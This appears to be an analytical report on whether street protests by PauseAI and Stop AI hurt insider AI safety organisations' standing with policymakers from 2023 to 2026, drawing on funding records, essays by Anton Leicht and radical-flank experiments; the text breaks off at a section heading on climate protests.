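# Whether AI pause protests damaged insider AI safety groups' standing with policymakers

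## The protest groups, the insider groups and the feared damage

AI safety is a research field and a loose political movement that aim to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Most people in the movement who have tried to influence governments have worked from the inside. They publish research, advise officials, place staff in government offices and lobby legislators. Since 2023, a much smaller number have protested outside AI companies' offices, calling for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, which the industry calls frontier AI. Some insiders and some of their donors have feared that the protesters would discredit the rest of the movement. This report examines whether that happened, mainly in the United States between 2023 and December 2026, with some evidence from Britain and the European Union.

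In this report, an insider group is an AI safety organisation that works through research, expert advice, staff placements and lobbying rather than public protest. A pause protest is a lawful public demonstration in favour of pausing or stopping frontier AI development. Civil disobedience is nonviolent protest that deliberately breaks the law, for example by blocking an office door.

### The insider groups and their funders

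Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, funds much of the insider groups' work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence to find how to do the most good per dollar. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, calls Coefficient Giving the main funder in the field and discloses that it is also Transformer's main funder.

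Coefficient Giving's grants to research institutes are easy to trace. Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026 in *Our Funding*. FAR.AI, which does technical safety research, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its backers included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences (the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Think tanks with a strong interest in AI risk include RAND, which also works on many other subjects, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

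The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known fellowship, which pays for technology specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, according to tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in 2022, once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon says it does not pursue particular policy goals or screen fellows for ideology.

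Some insider groups are lobby groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists among its lobbyists Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project lobby state legislatures, including Republican ones, and the Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, according to Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation and has ties to three political action committees, had raised $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave $20 million of that. In Britain, ControlAI has persuaded MPs and Lords to sign a statement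 on extinction risk. It flew a blimp over the 2023 AI Safety Summit but does not organise demonstrations. It also harshly criticises Coefficient Giving, so there are divisions among the insiders too.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is partly an insider group and partly a protest group. It is on the EU's register of lobbying organisations, as is normal for insider groups. It also published the March 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and it funds street protest. FLI says that its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and that it takes no money from Big Tech or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area.

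### PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The FLI letter inspired the name. Volpicelli (2023) reported in *Rag tag group*, an article for Politico, that five members stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels on 23 May, one with a placard that said a ten per cent risk of extinction was unacceptable. PauseAI's *About Us* calls this the group's first public action, but an early PauseAI list of protests includes actions at Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco a few days earlier.

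PauseAI is now a federation of national chapters, but PauseAI US is a fully independent organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who previously worked on wild animal welfare. Both organisations want a temporary pause until developers can show that more powerful systems are safe, and both keep strictly to the law. PauseAI US volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and law-abiding, organisers turn away signs with imagery such as blood, and one volunteer is assigned to keep the pavement clear. The source for these rules is a statement that a forum reposted together with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

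The protest groups have little money compared with the insider groups. FLI is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman's Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). FLI also announced a $200,000 grant to the American group in May 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *PauseAI US*, 2026). The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year, so Epoch AI's single grant of October 2026 would fund it for well over a century. The chapter's director, Joseph Miller, wrote in spring 2026, while appealing for donors, that it had no money beyond the end of June (*One year of PauseAI UK*, 2026).

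Stop AI grew out of a dispute over breaking the law. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI forbids. Kirchner was then organising protests under the name No AGI, and PauseAI US held one jointly with him outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024. The two men wanted to chain themselves to the company's doors, but PauseAI's leaders refused. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Later that year the pair founded Stop AI, which adopted bolder methods than PauseAI and made a bigger demand, a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence.

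Stop AI has been as hostile to the rest of the safety movement as to the companies. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at an EA conference to verbally abuse a speaker who chaired a trust that helps to govern Anthropic. In April another shouted through an event with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientific voices on AI risk. Reichstadter left the group in August 2025 after internal disputes. In November Kirchner allegedly assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence, and Stop AI expelled him and warned the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November after a reported threat. No attack followed, and Kirchner disappeared. The remaining leaders say they are committed to nonviolence.

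### The protests

Most of the actions have been tiny, and reliable head counts are scarce. The main ones up to mid-2026 were these:

- 23 May 2023, Brussels: five PauseAI members outside Microsoft's office.
- 1 November 2023, Bletchley Park, England: PauseAI outside the first AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies. No turnout figure.
- 12 February 2024, San Francisco: PauseAI US and No AGI outside OpenAI. No turnout figure.
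- 13 May 2024: PauseAI protests in thirteen countries before the AI summit in Seoul. No combined turnout figure.
- February 2025, San Francisco: police arrested three Stop AI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI.
- June 2025, London: a few dozen people outside Google DeepMind, over safety commitments that PauseAI said the company had broken.
- September 2025: hunger strikes by three people outside AI companies' offices. Reichstadter, who had already left Stop AI, fasted outside Anthropic in San Francisco, and the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi spent a week without food outside Google DeepMind in London.
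- 23 February 2026, Brussels: a PauseAI demonstration at the European Parliament, for which PauseAI obtained police authorisation. No turnout figure.
- Late February 2026, London: a march past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the peak at about 300, and one of the organisers claimed 500 over the whole day.
- 21 March 2026, San Francisco: the "Stop the AI Race" march from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" at the start, while the event page of Stop The AI Race shows 189 people as having gone. Its one demand was that each company's chief executive promise to pause if every other lab did the same.
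- April 2026, Washington: a PauseAI US demonstration on Capitol Hill, with meetings with members of Congress. Elmore was travelling to it when a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

Another march followed in September 2026. PauseAI's London protests had grown from fewer than 50 people each before mid-2025 to about 300 in February 2026. But PauseAI shared the February march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI already does, and the two groups turned out in roughly equal numbers. Illustrators came to protest about copyright, and other marchers about the water that data centres use. An official who saw the march would not necessarily have connected it with people who write papers about extinction.

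### How protest could damage insiders

The insiders feared a form of what sociologists call the radical flank effect. The term covers any influence, good or bad, that a movement's more radical members have on how its moderates are received. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) sets out two rival hypotheses. Moderates may look reasonable by contrast with the radicals, or observers may lump the two together so that the moderates suffer "guilt by association". The writer Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, warned of the negative effect when he said that a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters".

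Simpson and colleagues distinguish between radical demands and radical tactics, a distinction that fits the AI case well. PauseAI makes a large demand using very mild methods, while Stop AI makes a larger one and breaks the law in pursuit of it. If observers are put off by tactics rather than demands, most of the risk to insiders would come from Stop AI, which is the smaller group and the one that heckles insiders in public.

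Simpson and colleagues measured support among members of the public. The worry about AI protest is that it could lower insider groups' standing with a narrower audience, the officials and legislators they want to persuade. Standing here means how far policymakers will meet these groups, believe them and act on what they say. It shows in access, invitations, appointments and adopted proposals. A reputational spillover occurs when protesters change how others regard insiders, and it does damage only when it lowers the insiders' standing.

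For that to happen, three things must all be true.

A protest can damage insider groups' standing with policymakers only if policymakers notice it. Size is a poor guide to whether they will, since a protest by five people in Brussels got an article in Politico, which EU officials read. Still, most of the events above drew little coverage, and a member of Congress may never have heard of them.

Policymakers also have to attribute the protest to the insider groups, or at least to a single movement that includes them. There is evidence both ways. FLI both funds protest and lobbies, and Miller and Elmore both came from the EA and AI safety world. But PauseAI US disowned Stop AI, and Stop AI denounces nearly everybody. Few busy officials will look into this, however, and opponents can make the connection for them. Simpson and colleagues note that the leaders of a counter-movement may deliberately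 tie moderates to radicals to hurt the moderates.

Finally, policymakers have to treat the insider groups worse because of the protests. This is the hardest part to establish, because a group can also lose access when an election brings in an administration that dislikes regulation, and the loss would look much the same from outside. A hostile remark about protesters is not enough evidence either if the official who made it kept taking the insiders' calls.

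For a protest to damage the insider groups' standing, policymakers must notice it, blame the insiders for it and penalise them. All three steps together are less likely than any one of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has a 70 per cent chance of happening if the previous steps have happened. The chance of damage is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent.

### The grounds of an attack

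Hostility to AI safety groups is easy to find. Their opponents often call them "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think advanced AI could well destroy humanity. The word does not reveal what the speaker objects to, and an attack on doomers can rest on any of six grounds:

- EA funding: a few rich donors with an unusual philosophy pay for the research, the fellows and the lobbying.
- Extreme statements: someone in the movement has said that extinction is nearly certain, or has talked of force. The Center for AI Safety, an insider group, hired the podcaster John Sherman in 2025 and parted with him quickly once it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk.
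- Lab ties: links of money, staff or interest between safety advocates and AI companies, such as Anthropic's $20 million for Public First Action. The usual charge is regulatory capture, meaning that a company seeks rules in order to burden its rivals.
- Partisan ties: the advocates are really working for one political party, usually the Democrats.
- Street protest: marches, hunger strikes and blocked doors.
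- Violence: threats or attacks by people whom the critic connects with the movement, Kirchner's alleged threat among them.

Only criticism that cites street protests is direct evidence for the insiders' fear that protests damage their standing. A senator who objects to Moskovitz's money could have objected just as strongly if PauseAI had never existed. Criticism that cites extreme statements or violence is harder to classify, because only some of the people responsible have also been protesters. Each case depends on who the person was and whom the critic blamed.

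## Why some expect protest to hurt insiders and others expect it to help

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, describes how protest could damage insider groups' standing. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, and writes a newsletter on the politics of AI. He argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should not want to build a popular movement around it.

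Leicht used "movement" to mean any organised effort to turn worry about AI into a bloc of voters, including but not limited to street protest. Examples included PauseAI and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk. He also complained that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had begun steering young people into movement-building. Because his definition is so broad, evidence that supports his argument may not show that protest did any harm. If an official sneered at the book's title, for example, that would support his warning about movements but would not show that a protest had hurt anyone.

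Some of his objections are about policy and could prove right even if officials thought no less of the think tanks. He says a movement needs a fixed demand, while useful safety policy keeps changing. A demand to pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would have been unworkable by 2025. He also expects people with other grievances, about jobs or the environment, to take over the movement.

### How Leicht thinks the damage would happen

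Leicht says only a small expert audience knows the case for AI safety in any detail, so he predicts that the movement's public activities, including protests, will shape what everyone else thinks of it. People who disagree with him about tactics have also observed this lack of knowledge. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, a campaign against extinction risk from AI, writes in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most lay people and policymakers have not heard of that risk. He concludes that insiders worry too much about respectability when their real problem is that nobody has informed officials.

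Leicht supports the forecast with one precedent, the scandal around Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was effective altruism's most famous donor until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Leicht says the scandal hurt AI safety badly, even though it was "really not a big media story" compared with the coverage that visible protests tend to get.

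Leicht's comparison with the collapse of FTX is weak. The collapse was front-page news around the world, while most AI protests have drawn only a handful of reports. Leicht may mean only that few reporters dwelt on the link between Bankman-Fried and AI safety, which would be fair, but he gives no measure of the damage, such as lost meetings or withdrawn invitations. Bankman-Fried was also a donor, so if his fall hurt AI safety groups, it did so through their funding, which makes it poor evidence about the effects of volunteer protests.

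Leicht's later argument is also in some tension with an essay Leicht wrote seven months earlier, in February 2025. *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* argued that safety advocates had lost the advantage of being first to explain AI to politicians. In 2023 politicians had not yet formed views on AI. By 2025 they thought they understood it, and they associated AI safety with the Biden administration's approach to regulating technology. An aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken over SB 1047, a bitterly contested California bill on AI safety, and that was enough to discredit many advocates. The two essays are consistent if the public knows nothing about AI and officials have already made up their minds. But insiders' standing depends on officials, and if officials already had an unfavourable impression by February 2025, protests could do less further damage to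 that standing.

Nobody disputes that AI safety has political enemies, and Leicht expects a movement to give them material for attacks. Rousing the public, he argues, always involves awkward allies, association with more extreme positions and some overzealous statements, and opponents would blame the whole field for each blunder. This is also a forecast, and he names no occasion on which an opponent had used a protest in this way.

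Leicht says the damage would be much worse if the protesters and the policy organisations shared funders. He accepts that vocal activists can help moderates, as much research on other movements suggests, so long as audiences see the moderates as clearly distinct. He thinks that distinction is very unlikely to hold for a movement that AI safety donors have deliberately incubated.

PauseAI's shared-funder link was weak and ran mainly through FLI, not Coefficient Giving. Leicht's description of the movement-building push as "well-funded" also doesn't fit the protest groups. PauseAI says it spent under $600,000 in its first three years, across more than fifteen countries, and *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal for donations to PauseAI US, projected a budget of $440,000 for the year. However, PauseAI has been asking the wider AI safety field for much more money. If the big donors agreed,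 they would create the connection Leicht warned them about.

The last part of the argument concerns astroturfing, organising or paying for a campaign so that it looks like spontaneous public feeling. Leicht's example is the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike down in 2025. He credits genuine public opposition, voiced by the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. Senators believed the anger was real, and supporters of the moratorium had no good answer to it. Leicht thinks that if AI safety donors had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, supporters could have dismissed the flood of calls as astroturfing.

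He responds to the objection that a vote counts the same whoever stirred up the voter by saying that politicians do not much care about winning the 5,000 people who join an anti-AI campaign. They treat those people as a sign that far more feel the same way but have not joined anything. If they learn that donors recruited the 5,000, they stop trusting that sign, and they might also discount any real public concern about the same issue.

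In one sentence of this passage, Leicht reports on officials' behaviour at the time, writing that senior administration officials were watching AI safety's funding streams and "readily dismissing much input" that they could link to the field's major funders. He names no official and gives no example, so the claim rests on his word, though he does work among policy people in a position to know. If true, it is the strongest evidence in the essay that AI safety groups had lost standing, but he attributes the dismissals to the groups' links to those funders. He is again making a prediction when he says that officials would treat all public support the same way once they learned of a movement-building effort.

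### Leicht's concession

PauseAI had also campaigned against the moratorium, so on Leicht's theory the moratorium's supporters should have been able to cite PauseAI and call the public opposition manufactured. Leicht says in a footnote that they failed only because PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically in comparison to the Bannon-led push".

By September 2025, after more than two years of protests, the most detailed critic of movement-building had no example of PauseAI doing harm and one prominent example in which he thought it had not. His explanation may well be right, but it means his argument is about larger protests than anyone had organized by then, so the small early demonstrations can neither confirm nor refute it.

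Based on this forecast, Leicht advised donors to distance themselves very clearly from movement-building, and policy organisations not to try to use any momentum the protests created. He preferred narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, which combines its identity as a youth organisation with work on bills against child sexual abuse material. He reasoned that when one of these groups embarrasses itself, fewer people will connect it with AI safety. Leicht objects to donors and strategists setting out to build a movement, but has said he has no objection to ordinary people taking up the issue of their own accord.

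### The case for outside pressure

PauseAI thinks the insiders lack the backing of voters, and that respectability cannot make up for this. It argues that a legislator may believe everything in an expert's briefing and still do nothing, because none of her constituents has written to her about it and a fast-growing industry is pushing the other way. In February 2026, PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, which eight members attended. It reports that one of them, the Belgian Green Saskia Bricmont, agreed with its position but could not act on it without more public support.

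This is one conversation, which PauseAI recounted while asking donors for money, and a Green is not a typical legislator on regulation. It also shows a politician asking for public support, but doesn't show that demonstrations produce it. Still, Bricmont does not seem to have found the protesters an embarrassment, having met the group, agreed with it and wanted more people to support it.

Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, used to work in quantitative finance and compares politicians who are reluctant to voice unusual worries about AI to fund managers. Fund managers keep their clients if they lose money when everyone else does, but are finished if they lose it alone. Politicians who voice such worries also risk being wrong alone, and visible support from voters reduces that risk. In this account, the people who brief politicians still make the argument. The letters and marches only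 have to show that voters care, so it does not matter much if some of them are clumsy.

People with no sympathy for PauseAI describe politicians in the same way. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political operation, said in Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) that politicians claim to lead but typically "follow where the voters are". Leicht argued in his February 2025 essay that people tell pollsters they favour AI safety rules but do not list the subject among their priorities, so politicians gain little by acting on it. In an August 2026 interview for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he predicted that many members of Congress would avoid the issue until the midterm elections showed how much voters cared, and would then feel obliged to act.

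Leicht and PauseAI therefore agree on the problem but disagree about whether organising the voters would solve it. Leicht doubts it would, because a politician can satisfy a general demand for AI regulation with a measure that does nothing about catastrophic risk. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* found some evidence for this in a bill to halt data centre construction that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It concluded that safety was "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, and that the bill offered only a stopgap against development moving abroad. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* was more hopeful, arguing that extinction risk may get a hearing only because of worries about jobs and living standards.

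Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argued instead in 2023, while raising money for little more than her own salary, that outside pressure makes insiders look reasonable. People had repeatedly told her that anything done in the name of AI safety would reflect on everyone in the field. Some feared that AI companies would stop cooperating, and others that uncouth newcomers would upset delicate relationships in Washington. Elmore granted that this could happen. But she had come from animal advocacy, where she said people seldom voiced this fear. In her experience there, radical vegans made it easier for moderates to gain access. The Good Food Institute could celebrate an investment by the meat company Tyson Foods in a clean-meat start-up while the Humane League attacked Tyson on social media. She expected calls for a pause to help advocates of milder AI rules in the same way, by widening the range of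 positions politicians regard as respectable.

In the animal example, a company under attack is choosing whom to deal with and has an obvious reason to befriend the less hostile side. A legislator whom nobody is picketing has less reason to do so. Elmore also believed that contamination had been a bigger danger when the field was tiny, and that it would shrink as more people formed their own opinions about AI risk. Leicht's fear of protest also rests on how few people know the subject. By the time of the ChinaTalk interview, he was describing a press full of AI news. Most of that coverage concerned jobs, data centres and cyberattacks, so it may have done little to explain the case for AI safety. But if it did teach the public about the subject, then by Leicht's own reasoning each protest became less dangerous to insiders, even as the protests grew.

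In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), Leicht argued that radicals can make moderates look good only if there are moderates who want a milder version of the same thing, and that there were none in the case of a pause. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the data-centre bill within hours of its introduction, using phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht expected other lawmakers to follow, because condemning a pause would be the easiest way to show that their own proposals were not hostile to growth.

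That last prediction supports Elmore's argument more than he acknowledges. A senator who denounces the pause to make her own safety bill look sensible is using the radicals as a contrast, which is the benefit Elmore described. This helps insiders only if the senator has a safety bill to promote. The episode also tests only how senators respond to a demand. Warner and Fetterman were attacking a bill by two elected colleagues, so it doesn't show how senators react to protesters.

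PauseAI shares Leicht's fear that violent or lawbreaking factions could attach themselves to the movement. It lists this among the ways its own project could fail, and considers the damage reversible if its leaders disown the factions at once and catastrophic if they do not. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, also told Transformer that violence can tarnish a whole movement. PauseAI adds that public anger about AI will grow whether or not anyone organises it. Without a peaceful movement to join, it argues, angry people will find more hostile outlets, which could make any concern about AI safety look disreputable. If so, donors who avoid PauseAI to protect the insiders' reputation are putting that reputation at risk.

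### The insiders' own baggage

A third view is that insiders' reputation suffers mainly because of their own funders, past statements and ties to the AI companies. If so, keeping away from protesters would do little to protect it. Different people have argued for different parts of this view, and some of them also hold one of the other views.

Leicht made the case about money in *The Flood*, written in mid-2026. He expected employees of AI companies to spend new fortunes on politics, and warned that a tight cluster of funding groups in the style of effective altruism would be easy to identify, raise money against and attack in advertisements. His example was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First, which supports AI regulation, and Leading the Future, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others created to oppose it, fought over Alex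 Bores, a champion of AI safety. Bores lost despite about $19 million in spending to support him. Leicht reports that the spending frightened politicians so much that congressional leaders encouraged members to take no position on AI.

Leicht also describes a quarrel that did not involve protesters. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had published a draft bill that would turn the strongest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and, in exchange, override many other state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan, including one that showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht wondered whether a politician with new ideas about safety would now dare to propose them. If Trahan's colleagues became wary of safety groups after that, the cause was a registered lobby group's advertising.

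Worry about the donors arose early. In early 2024, when PauseAI was less than a year old and few in Washington could have heard of it, VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* asked whether policymakers there understood how much influence EA had. It noted that Congress had already expressed concern about a planned AI research partnership. In California, From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety* attacked SB 1047 on the grounds that one of its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety, had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

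Some criticism of insiders' messaging comes from within the AI safety movement. Longterm Wiki's summary of interviews about the movement's mistakes lists alarmist or off-putting messaging that alienated policymakers, mainstream researchers and possible allies. It also lists close relationships with the leading AI labs, which may compromise the movement's independence. These are the opinions of people in the field about how outsiders see them, so they are better evidence that people in the field worry about their standing than that they have lost it.

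Elmore is the most outspoken critic of the lab ties. In her 2023 case for protest, she warned that safety advocates who work at AI companies confuse the public, since few people would expect someone to help build a dangerous technology in order to protect them from it. Outsiders might conclude that the advocates were insincere or seeking regulatory capture. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* reports that she publicly commented "Sellout" when Joe Carlsmith, a former Open Philanthropy researcher, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. Her colleague Felix de Simone complained to Transformer that some people in AI safety still sort AI companies into good guys and bad guys. Both have an interest in this argument, because it answers the charge that protesters are disreputable by making the same charge against insiders. But David Sacks, an opponent of theirs who was then the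 White House's AI adviser, had said something similar a month before Carlsmith's announcement, when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

Leicht's February 2025 essay fits this view better than it fits his own later view. In it, he blamed the ground AI safety had already lost with governments on the backlash against Democrats, SB 1047 and the known affiliations of its experts. He mentioned public campaigning only in passing, saying that the few attempts at it had either backfired or come from "fringe actors" with poor message discipline. Protest became central to his writing only when he began predicting future losses.

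Protest could still do additional harm. A group that officials already distrust because of its donors may have less goodwill to help it withstand being associated with hunger strikers. Or its standing may already be so low that the association changes nothing.

### Where the predictions differ

Supporters of any of the three views could explain one official's hostility after the fact, but supporters of different views would expect different things from a larger body of evidence.

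| | If protest harms insiders | If outside pressure helps insiders | If insiders' own baggage does the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers cite | Marches, hunger strikes and blocked doors, held against think tanks and lobbyists by name, and more often as protests grow | The protesters' own demands, as an extreme that makes the insiders' proposals look modest | Donors, alarming statements, Anthropic and party politics, in much the same terms before and after protests |
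| Whether officials tell the groups apart | They do not, or they take a shared funder as proof of a shared cause | They do, well enough to prefer the insiders | It matters little, because groups with no link to protest fare just as badly if they have the same donors |
| Whether access fell | It fell after conspicuous protests, most of all for groups with ties to the protesters | It held or improved, especially with legislators who hear from worried voters | It changed with elections, stories about funding and campaign spending, whatever the protesters were doing |

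A loss of access would not by itself decide between Leicht's forecast and the view that insiders' baggage is to blame, since it could happen under either. Deciding would require evidence about when access was lost and what reasons were given. The stated reasons may be misleading, because an official who finds protesters distasteful may still prefer to complain in public about billionaires, which sounds more serious. If attacks on insiders never mention protest, that counts against Leicht, but less than it first appears to.

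It is harder to observe whether officials tell the groups apart, because they rarely have occasion to say so. Some critics do not distinguish between them. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* writes of "AI Doomer lobbyists and activists" and gives as examples the Center for AI Safety, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Americans for Responsible Innovation, all of them insider groups. This is the lumping together that Leicht feared, although none of the groups named protests.

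An official who ridicules the idea of extinction can still adopt much of what the people who worry about it propose. Obernolte, quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, said that the real dangers of AI did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". He later put his name to the draft bill with Trahan, which would have written several of the safety groups' aims into federal law. How officials treat the insiders' proposals is therefore better evidence of the insiders' standing than whether officials ridicule them.

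Leicht attributed the lack of harm in the moratorium fight to PauseAI's small part in it. He would therefore have expected little sign of harm in 2023 and 2024 as well, so those years are a weak test of his view. By February 2026 the London protests were much larger, and Stop AI had given opponents an alleged threat of violence to cite. If protest does damage insiders in the way he described, the signs should be much easier to find in 2026 than in any earlier year.

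## What studies of other movements found

Elmore drew on animal advocacy to argue that radicals help moderates, and Leicht accepts that they often do, as long as audiences can tell the two apart. Sociologists and psychologists have studied the question since the 1980s. Most of their work concerns civil rights, animals or the climate, and most of it measures what donors or the public think. Only a few researchers have tested how politicians respond.

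### Who paid for the civil rights movement

The research began in 1984, when the sociologist Herbert Haines published a study of how much money American civil rights organisations raised. He found that white donors gave more to moderate organisations, such as the NAACP, as more radical ones became prominent, although many people believed that black militancy had caused a white backlash against the whole movement. In a later book he ranked seven organisations from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the most radical, and followed their funding from 1952 to 1970. The reviewer for Southern Changes noted that the income figures had numerous gaps, as Haines admitted.

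The moderates' income could also have risen for other reasons, such as growing sympathy for civil rights. Simpson and colleagues point out that causation may be reversed, because activists sometimes turn to radical tactics when a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention.

Haines's finding has little bearing on AI safety. White donors in the 1960s were numerous, and many presumably knew the organisations only from the news. Insider AI safety groups instead depend on a handful of funders who know the field well. Coefficient Giving, for example, can recognise that Epoch AI is moderate without comparing it to protesters outside OpenAI.

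### Experiments on tactics and demands

Simpson and colleagues tested the idea with two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 Americans and one on the climate with 1,656. Every participant read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group whose demands and tactics varied at random.

In the animal experiment, the group whose description varied wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. It either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and company offices, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels over 15 years or to end their use within one year. It either marched or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The moderate climate group did research, lobbied state and national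 governments, and held peaceful demonstrations, so it was fairly similar to an AI insider group.

Participants then rated their support for the moderate group:

| What the other group was like | Support for the moderate animal group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
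| Radical demand, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Overall, radical tactics by the other group raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate one. Both are small gains of about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical demands did not significantly change support. Simpson and colleagues attribute the gain to contrast, because participants who had read about radical tactics saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more.

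PauseAI is closest to the third row, which combines a radical demand with lawful tactics. Support for the moderates was slightly higher there than in the first row, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. These experiments give no reason to think PauseAI's demand hurts the insiders, and little reason to think it helps them. The demand may well hurt PauseAI itself, since in the animal experiment a radical demand cut support for the group making it from 4.46 to 2.53.

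Stop AI is closest to the fourth row, although blocking a door is much milder than throwing stones. All the AI protest groups make large demands, so the most relevant comparison for them is between the last two rows. Adding radical tactics to a radical demand raised support for the moderates by only 0.05 points in the animal experiment and by 2.6 in the climate one. The benefit Elmore hoped for is smaller in this comparison than in the overall averages.

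The design also made participants more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about them in quick succession. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that if more time had passed, participants' opinion of the radicals might have carried over to the moderates. An official who hears about a hunger strike in September and meets a think tank in November has had that extra time. The effect did not differ by participants' party, which is mildly encouraging for insiders who lobby both Republicans and Democrats.

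Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, independently ran a similar test. They gave 485 people in Britain an invented newspaper article about a university that had cut back its sustainable catering. A larger group, PlanetVeg, and a smaller one, SuperGreens, objected. In one version both were peaceful, and in another both were violent. In the radical-flank version, PlanetVeg was peaceful while SuperGreens physically harassed people and injured a security guard.

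Support for PlanetVeg, which covered willingness to join its protests and give it money, was 3.36 on a seven-point scale when both groups were peaceful and 4.12 when SuperGreens was violent, a gain of half a standard deviation. But readers also thought PlanetVeg itself was slightly more extreme when SuperGreens was violent (2.32 against 2.08), although its description was identical. This looks like slight guilt by association, outweighed by the benefit of the contrast with SuperGreens.

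Dasch and colleagues' second experiment, with 455 Americans and a dispute over fracking, found a weaker effect. Support for the peaceful group rose from 3.56 to 3.83 when its rival was violent, but this could be due to chance. The increase was statistically significant among readers who already sympathised with environmentalism and not among unsympathetic readers, though the difference between the two sets of readers could also be due to chance. If the pattern is real, a violent flank would help insiders least with officials who already dislike AI regulation, who are the hardest to win over.

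### Evidence from climate protests

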